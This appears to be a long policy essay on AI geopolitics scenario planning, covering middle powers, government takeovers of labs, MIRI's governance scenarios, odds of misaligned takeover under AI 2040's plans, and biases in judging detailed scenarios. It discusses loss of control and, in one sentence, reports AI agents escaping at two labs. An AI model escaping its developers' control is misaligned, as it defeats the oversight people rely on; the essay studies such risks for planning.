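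Even so, the argument adds a possible outcome besides a race or a treaty. Both governments might slow AI down without any agreement, each because it fears its own opponents. Ngo noted that *AI 2040* mentions a "Domestic-first Plan A" only in passing. He thought a treaty would last longer if it built on rules that each country already had, and warned that leaders could use a deal imposed from above to increase their power at home.

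A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects, and would connect them only if they already accepted that there was a race to superintelligence. If so, a presidential campaign about AI might be mostly about jobs and unpopular companies, and the winner might have no mandate to negotiate with Beijing.

The experts in Brandt and Segal's survey were less sure that public anger would have much effect. When asked about large anti-AI protests, 44 percent thought the protests would make governance more coherent and 35 percent expected minimal impact. A faction with votes in Congress or a veto inside the Party is therefore a stronger candidate for inclusion in a scenario than a protest movement, unless the protests change who holds office.

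### Middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls it a "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power sides with a superpower and hopes it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Suppose a middle power puts these chances at 60, 50 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier conditions are met. The wager then has a 21 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). Even if the wager succeeds, the middle power has no protection if the superpower decides to ignore its sovereignty.

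That is a fair description of a middle power that has nothing a superpower needs, but some middle powers do have something. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, points out that the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone and cannot keep chips from its adversaries without its allies' help. A scenario in which export controls secure American leadership therefore depends on the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments. If two of them decided that their sales to China mattered more, that ending would become much less likely. Alexander's phrase about client states leaves out this possibility.

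The deal in *AI 2040* also needs Canada to host China's new data centres and Mongolia to host America's, so that each superpower would lose its new data centres if the deal collapsed. Either host might refuse to become a target or demand a lot in return. By contrast, middle powers add only detail to the project's Plan C. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting company, a coalition of Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea pushes hard for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let them develop frontier AI themselves. The deal fails anyway, because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors.

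Chatham House describes a different future, in which AI becomes multipolar because governments no longer trust foreign suppliers. It points to four trends that accelerated in 2025 and early 2026:

- Military spending is creating markets for local AI companies in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine.
- American AI companies are working more closely with the Pentagon, which makes other governments warier of them.
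- Governments are paying more for domestic technology, even when it is less mature.
- Investors increasingly doubt that the huge spending on frontier AI will pay off, and a market correction could shift attention to cheaper, open models.

Chatham House separates the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two. Chatham House concedes that the paper's conclusions are speculative and that both superpowers remain firmly ahead at the frontier.

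The Vassal's Wager and Chatham House's forecast are less opposed than they look. If having the best AI soon decides everything, a thriving European defence industry will not save Europe from dependence. If progress levels off, or if cheap models are good enough for most purposes, the wager secures protection from a winner that never emerges. A middle power unsure about takeoff needs a scenario of each kind. A policy halfway between obedience and independence can't address both dangers.

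### Companies, criminals and other non-state actors

Pavel and colleagues built their scenarios around the number of actors developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and wrote eight scenarios. They chose these scenarios for their impact and did not claim that these were the most likely ones.

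| Who gains or loses | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Non-state actors matter most in The Wild Frontier. Advanced chips become widely available, and models spread because developers release them, thieves steal them or they are cheap to build. Companies automate jobs quickly to keep up with competitors, criminals launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and some reckless developers train superintelligence without adequate controls. Governments lose power because they have to deal with all this at once. Nobody wins, and the disorder has no single cause that a treaty could remove.

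Cold War 2 also has several developers, but AGI remains so expensive that large companies and states crowd out everyone else. Whether criminals and radicals can change the outcome therefore depends largely on the cost of AGI. They can't build a frontier model yet, but they can download one that is only about three months behind. A team should ask separately who can build advanced AI and who can get a copy.

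The table defines each outcome by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth outcome, in which both gain at the expense of the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two because such gains often favour one side. That makes sense for RAND's American readers, but it removes the outcome that may matter most to an official in Brazil or Indonesia.

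"Non-state actors" is also too broad for deciding whom to add, because a terrorist group and a trillion-dollar company have different goals and means. Nearly 70 percent of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey expected the leading AI labs to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors. The heads of several labs had already joined the leaders of the Group of Seven at their June 2026 summit. A scenario in which a lab bargains with governments almost as an equal would need no further technical breakthrough.

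### Governments that take over AI companies

The reader who complained that *AI 2040* leaves out a government takeover argued that voters in an election about AI would reward whoever offered the simplest solution, and that nothing is simpler than seizing unpopular companies. The reader added that America had once taken the more drastic step of banning alcohol, and doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

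The complaint is only partly right. According to Hamamoto, Plan B puts the major American labs' staff, computing power and algorithms into a single project under the president's ultimate control. *AI 2040* therefore includes a takeover of sorts, but only alongside a campaign to sabotage China. It includes no takeover for domestic reasons, and none followed by a deal with Beijing, the combination the reader considered most natural.

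RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) included "U.S. Government Takeover" as one of its four scenarios more than two and a half years before *AI 2040* appeared. In this scenario, the U.S. government fears a catastrophe and monopolises data centres, algorithms and talent, perhaps with allies such as Britain. Other governments then start their own programmes to avoid being left behind. The table in the 2025 report does not list this scenario separately, because its "one actor" could be a company or a government.

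A president would have some legal basis for a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense".

The best available estimate of how likely this is comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that speeds up algorithmic research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

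The average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts gave 40 percent and the forecasters 28. The participants divided the total as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
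| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

The 4 percent for nationalisation covers only a project that begins in a private lab and moves to a government lab before it is finished. A government takeover of a company before the project began would count as a government lab. Seizing the model after training would not count at all, and three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a finished system. Plan B's merger of the major labs would count as a consortium, the most likely form, although most consortia need not involve coercion.

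The organisers also gave participants a dataset of 35 past American technologies in five groups. The share that came from government-led projects was 78 percent for megaprojects, 63 percent for ambitious scientific technologies, 57 percent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies and 23 percent for earlier AI. A statistical tool that weighted all five equally gave 59 percent. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but only slightly.

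They had some reason to give the history less weight. Private companies already lead in AI by a wide margin, and the government might move too slowly to catch up. None of the 35 cases involved nationalisation either, although 35 cases are too few to rule out something with a 4 percent chance. The estimate is still high enough that a scenario set should include at least one government-led project. Participants put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project at 46 percent. Who controls it matters because a general, a civilian department and a chief executive would probably use the same AI differently.

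### How many actors experts expect

Experts in Brandt and Segal's survey were divided over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The Council received 362 responses between April and June 2026. On a scale from concentrated (two or three capable actors) to diffuse (dozens), 46 percent expected this ability to be concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent of answers fell near the middle, so the average would describe a future that few respondents expected. Respondents agreed much more about governance, which over 80 percent expected to be more fragmented than coherent.

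The sample was 84 percent North American, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. The share expecting concentration fell with age, from 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 to 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 and over. Giving these three groups equal weight would put concentration at about 49 percent, so the near-even split doesn't depend on the number of older respondents. The shortage of respondents from outside North America is harder to correct, and people from those regions might see the prospects of other countries differently.

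Respondents also thought that events could change the number of capable actors. More than 60 percent expected capabilities to become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading lab or a serious accident occurred. More than 65 percent expected them to spread if there was a major open-source release or if poorer countries formed an alliance to pool computing power. A story that starts with six leading companies could therefore end with one government project or with forty developers, and its writers have to decide when the actors change.

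## Checking whether the order of events matters

If a government takes over a leading AI lab and the lab's best model also becomes public, the result may depend on which happens first, and an unordered list of events would not show which did. A government that takes over before the release can keep the model secret, but one that takes over afterwards gets a lab whose main product anyone can download.

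A list of end states also leaves out the order of events. The Centre for Future Generations' nine variables record whether AI can automate AI research and whether a treaty exists, but not which came first.

### Why early choices are hard to undo

Social scientists call such outcomes path dependent, but they often use the term loosely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) limits it to *increasing returns*, where each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. The paper takes four causes from the economics of technology: high set-up costs, learning by doing, the benefits of fitting in with what others do, and people's wish to back the expected winner. A national AI project would probably have all four. It would need expensive data centres, its staff would get better at running it, the armed forces would build other systems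 around it, and suppliers would plan on it continuing.

Economists usually advise ignoring spending that can't be recovered. Pierson answers that old investments often keep yielding benefits, while a better alternative may need a huge new investment before it yields any. A government can therefore have good reason to continue a project it would not start today.

Political institutions also persist because their designers often make them hard to change, to bind their opponents or themselves. Politicians who change course face the downsides now, while the benefits usually go to their successors. And whoever gains power early can rewrite the rules to keep it.

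American health care shows how much timing can matter. In the 1930s Roosevelt won public pensions but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped companies from raising pay but let them add benefits. Many offered health insurance, and workers came to expect it. If national health insurance had come before the wage controls, employers would have had much less reason to offer their own.

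In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses this history to warn against equating path dependence with increasing returns, since the wage controls worked by blocking an alternative. He also distinguishes processes in which the order of events matters from those in which only which events occur matters. One example is an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pierson considers order crucial here because early draws have the most influence on the final mix. Page points out that drawing black three times and then red leaves the same mix as drawing red first and then black three times.

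Both descriptions of the urn are correct, but Page's is more useful to a scenario team because it shows how much the team has to record. If every serious AI accident makes treaties more likely, the team only has to count accidents, but if an accident makes a treaty more likely only when inspectors can already work, the team has to record which came first.

### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It uses these scenarios to organise about 400 research questions.

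In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, which they can do without agreeing that they will ever need to use them. If they use the off switch, governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. They then pause development for months or years while they prepare a moratorium, which could last decades. The United States might begin the pause alone if it had a large lead, but its lead now seems small, so it would need China to pause too.

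In the US National Project, the US government tightens security at American labs, restricts exports and takes charge of a race to superintelligence. If it wins, it uses its decisive strategic advantage to shut down rival projects and perhaps to force other countries into an American-led order. It would have to stay ahead without provoking a war, keep the technology away from terrorists, control a system much smarter than its makers, and stop its own leaders from seizing power.

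In the Light-Touch scenario, companies keep making the main decisions, as they do now. Barnett and Scher see three ways this might end without disaster: an American actor gains a decisive advantage, defensive technology becomes good enough to protect people, or governments agree to monitor one another's AI. They think all three would require alignment to be fairly easy, and they doubt that it is.

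In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold AI back by threatening each other's projects with cyberattacks, corrupted training data or even strikes on data centres. This works only if each country can detect and stop a rival's dangerous project before it is finished. The labs' security also has to keep terrorists out while still allowing rival governments to get in.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
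|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

*Lock-in* here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgement and gave no probabilities. The ratings reflect their belief that people would lose control of near-term superintelligence by default. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower the National Project's rating for loss of control but might leave its rating for war unchanged.

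### Moving between the four

Barnett and Scher describe most of the scenarios as stages that a world could pass through, although the table presents them as alternatives. They think Light-Touch can't last, because governments will step in once private companies build systems that affect national security. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their work still described the current world as Light-Touch.

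| Move | What could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Light-Touch to US National Project | Washington wants sole control of a dangerous capability |
| Light-Touch to Off Switch | An alarming but survivable incident, or pressure from AI companies |
| Light-Touch or National Project to Threat of Sabotage | Rivals take fright while the labs are still easy to attack |
| National Project to Halt | The project finds that its own strategy is too dangerous |
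| Threat of Sabotage to Off Switch | Rivals let each other monitor and limit AI until deterrence becomes cooperation |
| Monitoring agreement to Threat of Sabotage | One side catches the other cheating |

Barnett and Scher also draw the scenarios as a rough tree. They say the tree assumes the world avoids catastrophe at each step, so it omits "the myriad failures", and that one could draw many more connections. These omissions keep the diagram readable but make a long route to a halt look as safe as a short one.

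Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent during Light-Touch, 30 percent during a National Project and 5 percent during a halt. A world that goes straight from Light-Touch to a halt has about an 86 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.9 × 0.95). If it goes through a National Project on the way, that chance falls to about 60 percent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95).

The surviving worlds also have different kinds of halt. MIRI considers authoritarian lock-in a more severe risk if the halt follows a National Project, because one country already has power over the others, and a relatively low risk if countries build the off switch together. The single "Mid" in the table covers both routes, so an official who wants a halt can't tell from it how much the route matters.

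### Strategies that are easier to start than to leave

In the earlier *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compare three strategies for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They give more attention to the difficulty of changing course. Which strategy they favour depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon such AI arrives.

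| Strategy | What it involves | When it is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Regulation, international cooperation and early work on defensive technology, with several developers | Alignment is easy and there is plenty of time; with 20 years or more, it may work even if alignment is harder |
| Strategic Advantage | The US or an alliance takes over its labs and races to a dominant position | Alignment is easy but AI is less than five years away, or alignment is moderately hard and rivals won't cooperate |
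| Global Moratorium | International limits on training and chips stop development above a certain level | Alignment is very hard and time is short, or AI is so close that even easy alignment leaves too little time to prepare |

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments may have to choose a strategy before they learn which one suits their situation. The ability to change strategy later is therefore valuable. Martin and colleagues think Cooperative Development can turn into either of the others, most easily into a moratorium, through gradually stricter limits. Strategic Advantage is much harder to leave, because arms races are difficult to stop and racing destroys the trust that cooperation needs. A government that starts racing too early may speed up AI development and provoke its rivals without gaining an advantage any sooner.

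A moratorium could give way to Cooperative Development, but if chips kept improving during the ban, progress might be dangerously fast after the ban ended. Martin and colleagues consider a move from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage infeasible. That may be true of a planned change of strategy, but it is less convincing if the moratorium collapses. Governments could come out of a failed agreement with far more computing power and strong reasons to race, which is the "dry tinder" critique of *AI 2040*.

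Barnett and Scher are more willing to plan for a National Project that turns into a halt, though they concede that the people in charge might have to give up power. The chance of success probably depends on when the project changes course. If it is well ahead, it can stop and use the time its lead provides to negotiate. If a rival has nearly caught up, stopping alone would give the rival the lead, so both sides would have to stop together after years of treating each other as enemies.

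### A deal before or after automation

A simple calculation shows how much timing can change the chance of an agreement. Suppose the United States and China have a 10 percent chance of signing a deal in each year before AI takes over AI research. Afterwards the chance is only 3 percent a year, because the leader no longer wants to share its advantage. These numbers, too, are invented. If automation comes after year 3, the chance of a deal within ten years is:

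1 − 0.9³ × 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.41

If it comes after year 8, the chance is:

1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.97² ≈ 0.60

The assumption could easily be wrong, because automation might frighten both governments and make a deal more likely. If the yearly chance is instead 3 percent before automation and 10 percent afterwards, early automation gives a 56 percent chance of a deal and late automation gives 37 percent. The table breaks down each total by when the governments sign, with rounded figures.

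| Effect of automation | Automation comes after | Deal signed before it | Deal signed after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a deal less likely | Year 3 | 27% | 14% | 41% |
| Makes a deal less likely | Year 8 | 57% | 3% | 60% |
| Makes a deal more likely | Year 3 | 9% | 48% | 56% |
| Makes a deal more likely | Year 8 | 22% | 15% | 37% |

If automation frightens governments into making a deal, early automation makes a deal more likely. But most of those deals come after automation, when one side may already be too far ahead for a deal to restrain it. If a deal made after automation is worth less than about 40 percent as much as one made before it, late automation is better, even though it makes a deal less likely. A team therefore has to estimate how well a late deal would work as well as how likely it is.

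Fear after an accident may also fade. Suppose the yearly chance of a deal is 3 percent, except that a serious accident raises it to 25 percent for two years. The ten-year chance is then about 56 percent (1 − 0.97⁸ × 0.75²), whether the accident happens in year 2 or year 7. The order of events matters if an accident raises the chance of a deal only when inspection equipment is already working. If the accident comes before the equipment, the ten-year chance is only about 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). This strengthens the case for building the equipment before a crisis.

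### Writing the order into a scenario set

Five events can happen in 120 different orders, far too many to turn into stories, but they form only ten pairs. A team can swap the two events in each pair and ask whether the ending changes or becomes much more or less likely. It then needs to keep only the pairs where the swap makes such a difference.

For each scenario, the team should also list which others can lead to it and which can follow it, as in the table of moves above. The list should include the moves that end in catastrophe, each with at least a rough probability, so that readers can compare direct routes to catastrophe with longer ones.

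Points of no return need their own entries. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a definition of lock-in that suits them well. Before the event, people are notably uncertain how something will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. Barnett and Scher's work suggests several candidates. A company might release an open model so capable that an off switch could no longer work. Countries might hide data centres in bunkers or on submarines. AI might become able to automate research with little computing power, in which case governments might have to delete the systems and would struggle to verify that others had done the same. MIRI adds that controls on chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

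The entry should name the option that each event rules out. For example, releasing a powerful open model might make a halt impossible while leaving governments free to invest in defences against misuse.

Some events reopen a choice. Martin and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could become possible after AI proves able to replace human scientists, or after an unaligned AI deliberately causes someone's death. A change of government could also reopen a choice. Pierson notes that governments can sometimes force everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system, but he considers that a modest case because switching was fairly cheap. Abandoning a national AI project would cost far more.

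An alarming incident may not have the effect a scenario's writer wants. Barnett and Scher point out that the same evidence convinces some people and not others. After AI agents escaped at Anthropic and OpenAI, the European Commission reportedly planned investigations, a much weaker response than a halt. A writer whose scenario has an accident lead to a treaty should explain whom the accident alarms and what they have the power to do about it.

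### When the order can be ignored

Events can often happen in a different order and still lead to the same outcome. In Page's example of the American West, whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold rushers went first affected which regions filled up in a given year, but people would probably have reached California anyway. Similarly, it may not matter much whether an American or a Chinese company releases a particular capability first if the other follows within three months and neither can do anything decisive in between.

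Page also says that history stops mattering in the long run if the world has a limited number of possible states, the chances of moving between them stay the same, and it can get from any state to any other, directly or through several steps. Suppose governments with loose AI rules have a 20 percent chance of tightening them each year, and those with strict rules have a 10 percent chance of loosening them. After ten years, a country that started with strict rules has a 68 percent chance of having strict rules, and one that started with loose rules has a 65 percent chance. A team that cares only about the rules in year ten could ignore where each country started.

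What happens along the way may still matter. If loose rules also carry a 2 percent yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the country that started with them has about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within the decade, compared with about 4 percent for the other country. Catastrophe violates Page's last condition because no path leads back from it. Automated AI research could violate the second condition by changing the odds of every later move.

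Markets can also lead different sequences of events to the same outcome. Pierson discusses the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who argued that investors usually rescue a better technology from a bad start because they can profit from its long-term success. He replies that this works much less well in politics, where leaders have short time horizons, few competitors and no simple measure of success. A scenario team can therefore worry less about which company's chip design takes an early lead than about which government agency takes charge first.

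Advanced AI could remove even the slow forces that have worn down old institutions. Forethought points out that rulers die, each generation has somewhat different values, and nobody can be sure that an institution will keep serving its founders' aims. A government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and keep copies of the original to check that its successors still had the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the goals of the other's systems. Researchers can't yet verify an AI system's goals reliably, but if they learn how, the rules in force when governments install such systems could last indefinitely.

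## Putting probabilities on scenarios

Even with a complete list of scenarios, an official couldn't decide how much to spend preparing for each one, because that depends partly on how likely it is. Scenario teams disagree about whether to give odds. Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors gave odds for its main plans, while the Centre for Future Generations wrote ten endings and gave no odds for any.

### Whether to give odds at all

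The Centre wanted to inform decisions under "deep uncertainty", where experts don't know the odds or can't agree on them, and did not try to predict a single outcome. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives a reason to avoid such predictions. Forecasters usually start from a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Nobody can calculate one for surviving the arrival of transformative AI, because it has never arrived.

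Experts' guesses also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap makes sense, since companies need time to put machines to work. But changing the framing can also move the estimate for a single definition by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues would prefer planners to prepare for plausible, consequential scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities.

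An official who declines to estimate how likely each scenario is still has to decide which safeguards to buy. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, saves $10 billion in one scenario and is useless in the others. On average it pays for itself only if that scenario has more than a 10 percent chance, so an official who buys it or turns it down is betting that the chance is above or below 10 percent. Scenarios published without probabilities also leave readers to supply their own, and someone who sees two endings side by side may treat them as equally likely.

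Probabilities can also show disagreements between co-authors that don't appear in their shared scenario. Larsen and Kokotajlo, according to Hamamoto, see about a 70 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over under Plan C, in which the leading American lab spends some of its lead on safety. Greenblatt, a co-author of the same scenario, puts the chance at about 20 percent. Lifland, who wrote the team's comparison of the plans, was "very much not confident" in his exact figures but confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

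The Centre's refusal to assign probabilities suits readers who only want to check how a policy would fare in each future. But a finance ministry that has to divide a budget among those futures needs at least rough probabilities, and will have to estimate them itself.

### The odds for Plan A

Sources give two different ranges for the chance that governments adopt Plan A. Hamamoto gives 3 to 15 percent, citing Lifland's comparison, a supplement to *AI 2040*, where five authors' estimates span that range. Friedman also attributes the range to individual authors. The summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5 to 20 percent.

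The wording probably explains most of the difference. The higher figure is for "Plan A (or something like it)", which includes similar plans and so can't be less likely than Plan A alone. Timing may matter too, because Kokotajlo gave the interview in late July and the authors were still revising their website in September. For the plan as written, 3 to 15 percent is the better figure because it comes from the authors' own supplement.

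Both ranges are odds of adoption. In the main text, the AI Futures Project says it does not expect governments to implement Plan A, but it presents the plan's effects as predictions. Those effects need separate odds, which assume governments have already tried the plan. The table combines the authors' odds of adoption with Lifland's estimates of what would follow, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column gives the remaining probability, assuming that a great future and a takeover cannot both happen.

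| Plan | Chance that it happens | Misaligned takeover | Great future | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| C: leading lab burns some of its lead | 10–20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The last column shows the intermediate outcomes. Lifland thinks that under Plan A, an outcome that is neither a takeover nor a great future is slightly more likely than a takeover. It might be a dictatorship, a damaged world, or a comfortable but disappointing one. A set of scenarios with one good ending and one bad one would leave out all three.

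Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, which the 80,000 Hours summary compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone (about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers). This is hard to reconcile with the individual authors' estimates in the supplement, which range from 19 to 30 percent for a misaligned takeover under Plan A. Kokotajlo may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe, or he may be assuming that governments carry out the plan well, whereas Lifland's figures cover good and bad attempts. Lifland's 28 percent estimate for takeover presumably also allows for the 48 percent chance that the deal breaks down or is seriously impaired, so multiplying the two would count the breakdown twice.

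These odds affect what people should do now. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that some ways of promoting it make things worse if it fails. For example, the employees who worry most about safety may alarm the public by resigning in protest, but they also leave their companies less careful. Mowshowitz rejects much of Alexander's argument, but the table shows why the trade-off matters. With the midpoint of each range as its weight, the five plans avoid a takeover in about 35 percent of futures, and Plan A accounts for less than a fifth of those.

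By the same rough figures, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by three percentage points would add about 1.1 points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. Lowering the chance of avoiding a takeover in every other future by a little over one point would cancel that gain.

### Ten likely steps, twenty unlikely routes

Readers who judge a story by the probability of a typical step will overestimate how likely the whole story is. The earlier example had ten steps at 80 percent each but only an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. Five more steps at 80 percent would cut that to about 3.5 percent (0.8¹⁵), though they might make the story more vivid. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged this trade-off. The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

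The opposite mistake is to dismiss an ending because one story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose an ending can come about in 20 ways, each with a 1 percent chance, and no two can happen together. The ending then has a 20 percent chance. If the 20 ways were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Showing that one of the 20 routes is impossible therefore lowers the estimated chance of the ending by only about one percentage point. An objection to something that every route needs lowers it much more. If all 20 depend on an AI escaping human control, and that is half as likely as the team thought, the chance falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote belong to one route to extinction, but nearly every route depends on people failing at alignment. Buterin's point about defences is a stronger objection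 than a complaint about the vote, because better defences would block many routes.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also produce an estimate that is too low. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At roughly even odds for each, Trump had about a 2 percent chance (0.5⁶). He won the nomination. One upset can't prove a 2 percent estimate wrong, but the later stages should have had higher odds than the early ones, because a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that make the next three easier.

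Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, which was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn later thought he had been wrong to conclude that the plan was unrealistic, because the problem itself is very hard. Mowshowitz replied to such complaints that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely.

The reply is correct about surprises in general. If 50 independent shocks each have a 3 percent chance of happening in the next decade, the chance that none does is only about 22 percent (0.97⁵⁰). But Plan A depends on particular surprises, each still improbable: an American president who wants the deal, a Chinese government that accepts it and inspection equipment that works in time. If each had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent, near the top of the authors' range.

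Hobbhahn's complaint is therefore fair as a judgement of Plan A's chances, which its authors also put low, but much weaker as an argument that no negotiated slowdown will happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there were too many other possible deals to fit into one flowchart, and some of them need fewer things to go right.

A team can avoid much of this confusion by giving odds for early branches instead of whole stories. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends starting with the branches nearest the root of the tree because they hold the most probability. A branch is always at least as likely as anything that grows out of it, so it is better to estimate the odds that "the two governments sign some deal by 2030" than the odds of a 90-page account of one deal. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the debate about AI risk to test a way of finding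 useful questions for such a tree. They asked experts for simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one question changes the odds of another.

### Why details persuade people

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people overestimate the probability of a detailed claim. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

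Professional forecasters have also rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem over three times as likely even though it required more to happen.

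Later research found that the mistake depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, the share who got it wrong fell from 91 to 22 percent (*The Dependence of the Conjunction Fallacy on Subtle Linguistic Factors*, 1988). Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed, then ran joint experiments with Mellers as arbiter. Their paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), reported that Fiedler's kind of question did not always remove the mistake.

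Payment and discussion also reduce errors. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda question in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*. Of the people who answered alone and without a reward, 58 percent got it wrong. Paying people for the right answer cut this to 33 percent, and also letting them discuss the question in groups of three cut it to about 10 percent.

None of these experiments used AI scenarios, but the last one suggests that a scenario's readers are more at risk than its writers. The writers have some protection because they discuss the scenario for months and often give explicit odds. Most readers read it alone and never compare it with the simpler claim inside it. They may find the whole race ending of *AI 2027*, with its theft, leak and vote, more believable than the bare statement that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. A team could test this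 by asking one group of readers how likely the full story is and another how likely the bare statement is.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied omissions in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same for a tree with three of the named branches removed. They should have added the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it.

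| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 22.7% | 61.1% |

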